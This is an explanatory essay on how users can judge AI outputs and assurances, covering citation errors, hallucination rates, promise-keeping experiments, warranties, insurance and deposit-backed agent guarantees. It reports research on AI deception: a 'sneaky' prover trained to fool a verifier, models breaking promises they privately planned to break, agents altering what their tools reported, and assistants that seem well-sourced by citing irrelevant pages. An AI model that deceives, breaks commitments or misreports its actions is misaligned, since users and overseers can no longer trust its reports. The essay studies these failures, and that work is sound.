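A careful, well-organized letter used to be some evidence that its writer had done the work, because writing one took effort. A language model can produce such a letter for a false claim as easily as for a true one. Length and polish are then uninformative, like a diploma in Spence's model when education is equally hard for both groups of workers.

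Work can be strong in substance but poorly presented, and someone who judges such work by its looks will undervalue it. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a report by a firm that compares AI models, covers a test in which models prepare spreadsheets, presentations and memos. Google's Gemini 4 Argon met 65% of the grading criteria, the highest share the firm had recorded, but its presentation rating was 1308, far below its analysis rating of 1576.

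Real evidence for a claim would probably have turned out differently if the claim were false. For example, passing a test is real evidence that a program works if a faulty program would have failed the test. If the model wrote the test, the user should check the test too. A citation is real evidence if the source exists, supports the claim and applies to the case at hand.

Models' citations often fail one of these conditions. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), models fabricate 3% to 13% of the web addresses they cite. The paper also reviews tests of research agents, which search the web and write long reports. In a 2025 test, the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with web search. In a 2026 test based on 100 tasks from the search service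 Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

These tests don't check separately whether an address exists, so they overstate how reliable citations are, according to the paper. For example, if 8% of an assistant's links were invented and 85% of the real pages supported its claims, only about 78% of its citations would lead to a real page that supports the claim.

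The tenant can catch an invented web address in seconds by clicking on it. Checking whether a real page says "fourteen days" may take a few minutes, and noticing that the page describes another state's law, or a version since amended, takes longer still. An assistant could therefore seem well-sourced at little risk by citing real but irrelevant pages. The tenant could check a citation much faster if the assistant had to quote the sentence it relied on and give the state and date.

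### Training answers to be easy to check

Developers can also train models directly to produce work that users can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that training a model only to get the right answer to grade-school mathematics problems can make its written solutions harder to follow.

Their alternative trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, was rewarded for solutions that the verifier accepted, but these had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and incorrect when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the process. The sneaky solutions trained the verifier to spot well-disguised errors, so the helpful prover couldn't succeed merely by sounding convincing.

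During training, the helpful prover solved more problems and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had acted as a judge in training. This is encouraging for users who know less than their assistant. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same method can produce a more skillful deceiver if the reward is wrong. The training also needs an answer key, and legal opinions are harder to set out step by step than grade-school problems.

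### How a published rate gives words a meaning

When the tenant can't check an answer, or doesn't have time to, another person's checks can help her. Suppose a tester asks the tenant's assistant 1,000 questions about housing law. It says "I'm certain" with 500 answers, of which 460 are right, and "I think" with the other 500, of which 300 are right. Once the tester publishes these counts, anyone who has read them can take "I'm certain" to mean a 92% chance that the answer is right, and "I think" to mean a 60% chance. The phrases are still as easy for the assistant to say as before, and any other two would work as well, as long as it uses them consistently.

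Leading models differ greatly in how often they give an answer when they don't know one. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge in which a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported in November that it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum effort setting.

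This rate is the denominator of a likelihood ratio, because it measures how often a model answers questions that it can't get right. The numerator is 1, since a model by definition answers every question that it gets right. The fact that Astra answered therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.59, or about 1.7, similar to that of the sycophantic assistant's agreement. For Argon the ratio is 1/0.04, or 25.

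If each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, Astra would also give about 24 wrong answers, so 72% of its answers would be right. Argon would give fewer than two wrong answers, so 97% of its answers would be right. The table applies the same rates to easier and harder subjects and leaves out partial answers.

| Questions the model can answer correctly | Chance that an answer from GPT-6.2 Astra is right | Chance that an answer from Gemini 4 Argon is right |
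|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 91% |
| 60% | 72% | 97% |
| 90% | 94% | 99.6% |

The gap is widest on hard subjects, where a user most needs to know whether to look further. The table is based on the assumption that a model's actual rate is the same for every subject, but the rate may vary.

Models also differ in how much they know, and two models with similar overall scores can differ widely in how often they give wrong answers. In September, on an earlier version of the test, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 51%. Argon answered 50% correctly with a rate of 15%. Their overall scores were almost equal, at 43 and 42, because the score subtracts only one point for each wrong answer. But the tenant loses four hours with each wrong answer and saves only one with each right answer. If she relied on every answer to 100 such questions, she would save about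 20 hours with Argon and lose about 12 with GPT-6 Astra.

Other tests penalize errors more heavily. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the company Harvey, judges compare each piece of work with its source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

Publishing error rates may also change what developers aim for. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that tests with no penalty for wrong answers had encouraged developers to build models that attempt every question. In the firm's current overall index of model ability, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and avoiding hallucination for 5% (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A developer that cares about its ranking therefore has some reason to train a model to decline to answer, but more reason to increase its accuracy.

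### From the test to ordinary use

A published rate describes one model, at one setting, on one set of questions. Argon's rate was 15% in September and 4% on a revised test released in October, which dropped questions that had become too easy and added new ones. With a rate of 15%, the 97% in the example above would be 91%. Memorized questions could also distort a rate, but across 86 models, scores on the public questions and the firm's private ones differed by an average of only 0.2 points.

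Error rates with the same name can measure different things. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra listed a hallucination rate of 4.2% on the afternoon of the release and 2% about two hours later. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the model's performance. Later that month, Artificial Analysis put the model's hallucination rate at 51%. The two organizations were evidently measuring different things, and a user who saw only one of the figures could be badly misled about how reliable an answer was.

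Even a model with a very high success rate on single questions can still cause trouble in daily use. In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four similar ones. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family.

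Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The drop still matters to a user who relies on many answers. If 97% of Argon's answers were right and its errors were independent, she would have a 46% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in 20.

The tenant's question also differs from a test question in two ways that could change the error rate. Her assistant may be able to search the web, which should lower the rate, but she has told it what she believes, which could raise it. A rate from neutrally worded questions doesn't measure the effect of stating a belief. To show how much evidence "you're right" provides, a tester would have to publish how often each model agrees with users' true claims and how often it agrees with their false ones.

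## Money and liability behind an assurance

A promise is about what a model will do later, so the user can't check it when she hears it. Suppose the tenant is thinking of letting her assistant handle her email to the landlord, and its reply is, "I won't send anything until you approve it." She has to decide whether to give it access to her account before she can find out whether it waits for her approval.

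### How often models keep their promises

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six standard games with three to five players. In one game, each player has five tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally. With three players, someone who promises five tokens and contributes none gains 2.5 compared with keeping the promise, while the other two lose 2.5 each. The researchers showed the model what every player, including itself, had publicly announced, told it to maximize its payout, and asked what it would actually do. Breaking a promise carried no penalty.

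The models broke 56.6% of their promises on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B, a small open model, to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. They took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of those to gain at its expense.

The researchers chose the announcements themselves and covered every combination, so that all the models faced the same situations. A model that ignored its announcement and always picked the action with the highest payoff would break half its promises in the three games with two options and five-sixths in the three games with six. If each game counts equally, that averages 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's rate. Its promises apparently had no influence on what it did, so another player could have learned nothing from them. Models might be more likely to keep promises they had made themselves.

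When models broke a promise, most of their explanations showed little or no sign that they had noticed. That fits a model following a rule for picking high payouts better than one plotting to deceive, although the prompt had asked for only brief reasoning. Theory also predicts that players will pick the higher payout when a game is played once and nobody punishes a broken promise. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, likewise find that recent models consistently choose the selfish option in one-shot dilemmas.

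A follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), had models make their own promises over ten rounds. In each round, GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a private plan, publicly announced an action and then acted. The share of broken promises ranged from zero to 98.6%, depending on the model and the game. Claude broke none in a game where the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. In that game, a player who expects the others to keep their promises usually does best to keep its own.

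In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its promises and Llama broke 98.4%. The GPT-5.2 players ordered the expensive dish, which left them all worse off than if they had all ordered the cheap one. The Llama players announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, so their broken promises did the group no harm. Both models had nearly always written in their private plans that they intended to break the promise. Claude broke every promise in the first round of this game but only 6% in the second, so its later record would have been a poor guide for someone meeting it for the first time.

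### When a warranty separates good providers from poor ones

A promise is more credible if breaking it costs money. Like education in Spence's model, a warranty separates good providers from poor ones if only the good ones gain more from being believed than the warranty costs them.

Suppose a provider can charge $1 more per task if users believe its system is good. A good system fails on 2% of tasks and a poor one on 20%. If a warranty pays $20 for each failure, a provider with a good system expects to pay $0.40 per task and keeps $0.60 of the extra dollar. A provider with a poor system expects to pay $4 per task, so it is better off not offering the warranty.

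For a payout of *D* dollars, the good provider gains from the warranty if 0.02*D* is less than 1, and the poor provider loses if 0.20*D* is more than 1. Only the good provider will therefore offer a warranty with a payout between $5 and $50. Below $5, both providers offer it, so users can't use it to tell them apart, and above $50 neither offers it.

The table shows how this range changes when claims or users behave differently.

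| Situation | Lowest payout that deters the poor provider | Highest payout the good provider will offer |
|---|---|---|
| Every failure is paid, and nothing else | $5.00 | $50.00 |
| The provider disputes claims and pays for one failure in five | $25.00 | $250.00 |
| Users also collect on 5% of the tasks that succeeded | $4.17 | $14.49 |
| Users take less care, which adds 6 points to both failure rates | $3.85 | $12.50 |

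If providers pay only one claim in five, an advertised $20 warranty is worth an average of $4 per failure, and the poor provider can afford to offer it. Unfounded claims and careless users cost the good provider so much that it would withdraw a $20 warranty, even though its system is as good as before. A user who knows she will be paid if the task fails might give vaguer instructions or stop reading the letters before they go out.

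A warranty also fails if the provider can't pay. Suppose a company with a poor system and $10,000 in the bank sells 100,000 tasks, each with a $20 warranty. It earns an extra $100,000 from being believed and owes $400,000 for 20,000 failures. If its owners can take out the profits and let the company go bankrupt, they lose at most the original $10,000.

Users pay for the warranty through the higher price. They get some of that money back, because the good provider's $0.40 per task goes to users whose tasks failed, so users who never claim subsidize those who do. By contrast, the effort that Spence's workers put into education is used up.

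A payout large enough to be informative may still be too small to compensate the user. If a failure costs the tenant $200, a $20 payout leaves her $180 short. Covering the whole loss would cost even the good provider an average of $4 per task, so it would have to charge her separately for that coverage, as insurance.

### Whose guarantee it is

A language model owns nothing, so the guarantee comes from its provider. If the provider charges an extra $1 per task and pays $20 for each failure, it shows that it expects to fail less than 5% of the time. The tenant learns something about how reliable the answers are on average, but she can't tell from the guarantee whether her own answer is one of the failures, because the same $20 applies to every answer.

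A user can learn something about a single answer from the promised payout if the payout depends on what the assistant said. Suppose the provider earns an extra $1 for each answer marked "certain" and pays $20 if that answer is wrong. Marking an answer then makes the provider money on average only if the answer has more than a 95% chance of being right. The provider could use a separate program to predict which answers meet that standard and mark only those.

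The provider could instead train the model on its losses, using the reward that Wu and colleagues derived from users' decisions, with the threshold set at 95%. The fact that the model answered would then be informative even if every answer carried the same payout. If the provider does neither, it pays for the failures and the model keeps saying "I'm certain" as often as before.

### Refunds and payment by result

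Intercom sells an AI customer-service agent called Fin with a money-back guarantee. According to Fin's website, a business that isn't completely satisfied can get its money back, up to $1 million, if it tried Fin in at least 250 conversations within its first 90 days. Faughnan, in *What is the Fin Guarantee?*, adds that only new customers qualify.

Intercom promises refunds with no questions asked, which leaves little to dispute. But the refund can't exceed what the customer paid, which limits how well the guarantee separates good agents from poor ones. Suppose 60% of a poor agent's customers ask for a refund, compared with 5% of a good agent's. The poor agent's seller still keeps 40% of its revenue. If running the agent costs 25% of revenue before refunds, both sellers can offer the guarantee and make a profit.

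Intercom also has a stronger guarantee, according to *What is the Fin Guarantee and is it right for you?*, a post by its competitor eesel AI. Large customers who join a separate program receive $1 million if Fin resolves fewer than 65% of their conversations. Intercom could therefore pay a customer more than the customer spent, but the guarantee's value depends on what counts as resolved. *Intercom resolution pricing explained*, by Aimdoc, which also promotes an alternative, reports that Intercom counts a conversation as resolved if the person chatting with Fin confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help.

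Intercom charges for Fin by the resolution. In Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin*, an Intercom executive says, "We now carry a lot of the risk," because poor performance means less revenue. This is true of failures that customers notice. But if the tenant asks her landlord's customer-service agent about the deadline, believes the wrong answer and leaves, the conversation counts as a resolution under the definition Aimdoc reports.

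Suppose an agent answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gives believable wrong answers to 20 and passes the other 20 to a person. Its seller charges for every question that isn't passed to a person, so it bills for 80. If the agent instead marked the 20 wrong answers as uncertain, and those customers asked for a person, the seller could bill for only 60 and would lose a quarter of its revenue. Payment by result therefore rewards false assurances unless someone later checks the answers.

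### What insurers add

An insurer can cover a guarantee that an AI provider couldn't pay out on itself. Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) slides describe how a provider can add a performance guarantee to its product and buy insurance against having to pay out on it. They also explain that past accuracy may not last, because the questions may change once people start using the system and the right answers may change too. A state might amend its deposit law, for example.

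In February 2026, Mosaic, a specialist insurer, and Munich Re, which insures other insurers, introduced up to €15 million of such cover for AI vendors (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). It pays when a system misses an agreed accuracy target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that the target depends on the model and the guarantee the vendor has given its customer. Armilla, a startup, offers vendors a similar guarantee backed by a group of reinsurers, according to GARP (2025), an association of risk professionals.

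Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions* presents such guarantees as a way to reassure customers who would otherwise want lengthy trials. How much they should reassure a customer depends on how the insurer sets its prices. With the $20 warranty, the good provider's expected payouts are $0.40 per task and the poor provider's are $4. If the insurer charged each provider 10% more than its expected payouts, the premiums would be $0.44 and $4.40, and only the good provider would buy the cover. If the insurer couldn't tell them apart and charged both $0.50, both would buy it and offer the warranty. An insured guarantee is therefore only as informative as the insurer's testing, and a user would learn more from the premium than from the guarantee.

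Other policies cover the businesses that use AI. Cowbell, a US insurer, launched one for small and medium-sized firms in November 2026. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports that the policy covers losses when an agent produces inaccurate outputs, exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval. Standard business policies increasingly exclude AI, according to *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs* (Rosanes, 2026). The firm using the agent buys this cover, so the policy compensates for broken promises but doesn't show that the agent's developer expects to keep them.

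An insurer that also monitors the agent has a more direct reason to prevent failures. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a startup that plans to monitor all of a company's agents, block bad actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money.

### What the law makes providers pay

Liability imposed by law works like a mandatory warranty. Good and poor providers are both subject to it, so it doesn't help a user tell them apart. It can still make false assurances rarer, because they cost the provider money. A provider's own terms can be more informative, since a company that voluntarily accepts more liability than its competitors is offering a warranty in Spence's sense.

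A business can be held liable for what its chatbot says. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had wrongly told him he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own words.

The company that develops the underlying model usually owes much less. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's May 2025 business terms and Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms cap their liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under that cap, a business that paid $50 a month could recover at most $600, even if a failure cost it $100,000.

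In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive makes producers liable for defective software, including AI systems, placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers personal injury, damaged property and lost data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses such as the tenant's, which national law still governs.

### Deposits behind promises

Hua and colleagues point out that people seeking compensation today often depend on records held by the company they are complaining about. The agent's own account may be unreliable too. They cite an investigation of a 2026 security breach in which agents had altered what their tools reported in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

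Their proposal, verifiable agent insurance, backs a promise with a deposit. The provider writes the promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "This assistant sends email only to people on this list." The provider then registers the rule on a blockchain, where nobody can change it unnoticed, and deposits money there. In the researchers' example, the deposit is 1 ether, a digital currency, and each violation triggers a payout of 0.1 ether.

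While the agent works, software records each action the agent takes through its tools and each permission the user gives. After every record, the software sends the user a signed code calculated from all the records so far. If anyone later alters the records, they no longer match the code.

A user who thinks the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a small bond. The provider then has three days to send the records to an independent verifier, which compares them with the codes and applies the rule. If the agent broke the promise, or the provider can't produce matching records, the user gets the payout and her bond back. Otherwise, the provider keeps the bond.

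Hua and colleagues tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks. The rules detected a violation in 63.6% of the 709 runs that contained one. The rate was over 90% when the violation was a successful attack using planted instructions, but only 16% to 19% in customer-service tasks, where users often consented in ordinary conversation that the records didn't capture. When the researchers had the agents record such information in a fixed format, overall detection rose to 79.8%. The rules raised false alarms in 6.7% of the runs without a violation, and in 7.4% with the better records.

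These error rates would greatly narrow the range of payouts that separate good agents from poor ones. Suppose a good agent breaks its promise in 2% of sessions and a poor one in 20%, and users collect whenever the check reports a violation. With the original records, the good agent's provider would pay out in 7.8% of sessions, mostly because of false alarms, and the poor agent's in 18.1%. If being believed is worth $1 per session, the payout would have to be between about $5.50 and $12.80, whereas a check without errors would allow anything between $5 and $50. For a reliable agent, reducing false alarms matters more than catching the last few violations.

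The system works for the assistant's promise not to send anything without approval, because the records show whether an approval came before each email. It can't back the statement "The deadline is thirty days," because the records show only that the assistant wrote it. Even for actions, the records may be incomplete. If an agent runs a command, they show the command but not everything the command did.

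The deposit in the example also covers only ten violations, after which claimants must wait for the provider to add money. A dishonest provider could trigger violations in its own sessions and collect the deposit before any real user filed a claim. Hua and colleagues note that this would work only once, because everyone could see that the deposit was gone.

### When a larger stake could backfire

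If a provider can easily return under a new name, the threat of losing its reputation may not deter it from cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that handles more money as its reputation improves. In each period, the agent can work honestly for a fee, or steal some of the money and start again under a new identity. A better reputation gives it more future fees to lose, but also more money to steal.

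In their baseline numbers, the fee is 6% of the money handled and a thief can take 70%. An agent handling $1,000 therefore earns $60 per period or steals $700. Suppose it values money one period later at 95% of money now. If its reputation never changed, its present and future fees would be worth $60/0.05 = $1,200, so it would stay honest. If it valued next period's money at only 90%, they would be worth $600 and it would steal. (These figures ignore what the thief could earn under a new identity.)

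A stake, which is a deposit the agent loses if it steals, can deter the less patient agent from theft. With a $150 stake, it would gain only $550 from theft, less than the $600 it could earn honestly. But the agent can't use the staked money elsewhere, and it bears that cost in every period it works honestly.

Suppose locking money away costs the more patient agent 5.5% of the stake per period. A $100 stake then reduces the value of theft from $700 to $600, but it reduces the value of honesty by $110, from $1,200 to $1,090. Stealing becomes slightly more tempting, but the agent stays honest because honesty is still worth more. Gatta and colleagues prove that, in the slow-changing case they solve exactly, a larger stake never turns an honest agent into a thief. The proof assumes that each dollar locked away costs less per period than the fee on each dollar handled.

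If that assumption fails, a larger stake could lead the agent to steal. At a cost of 10% per period, a $500 stake would reduce the value of both honesty and theft to $200. With any larger stake, the agent would do better to steal, although it would have been honest with no stake. Gatta and colleagues leave such "over-staking" to future work. They suggest that a market could reduce the cost by paying interest on the stake.

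### When AI makes effort cheap

Paying $20 for a failure costs the same with or without AI tools, but these tools can weaken signals that depend on effort. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) studies job applicants who can use AI to write their applications. Weaker applicants save more effort by using it, which shrinks the difference in effort that made a good application informative.

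When AI lowers the cost of producing a good application, proving one's ability can become more costly. In an example using Spence's numbers, being recognized as able is worth 1 to an applicant, and an application of quality *y* costs a weak applicant *y* and an able one *y*/2. An employer can tell them apart by requiring a quality of just over 1, which costs the able applicant about 0.50. If AI lowers the costs to 0.20*y* and 0.15*y*, the employer must require a quality of just over 5 to deter weak applicants, which costs the able applicant about 0.75.

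If no application could reach a quality of 5, the employer would learn nothing from applications. Vaccari cites two 2025 studies that found written applications becoming less informative. One also found that employers were paying more attention to work histories.

Employers can also ask for evidence that is harder to produce with AI, such as a supervised work trial. In Vaccari's model, enough of this evidence lets employers tell able applicants from weak ones without relying on the written application. But a smaller increase in supervised testing can leave employers knowing less, because the seller of the AI tool may respond by redesigning and repricing the tool for weaker applicants.
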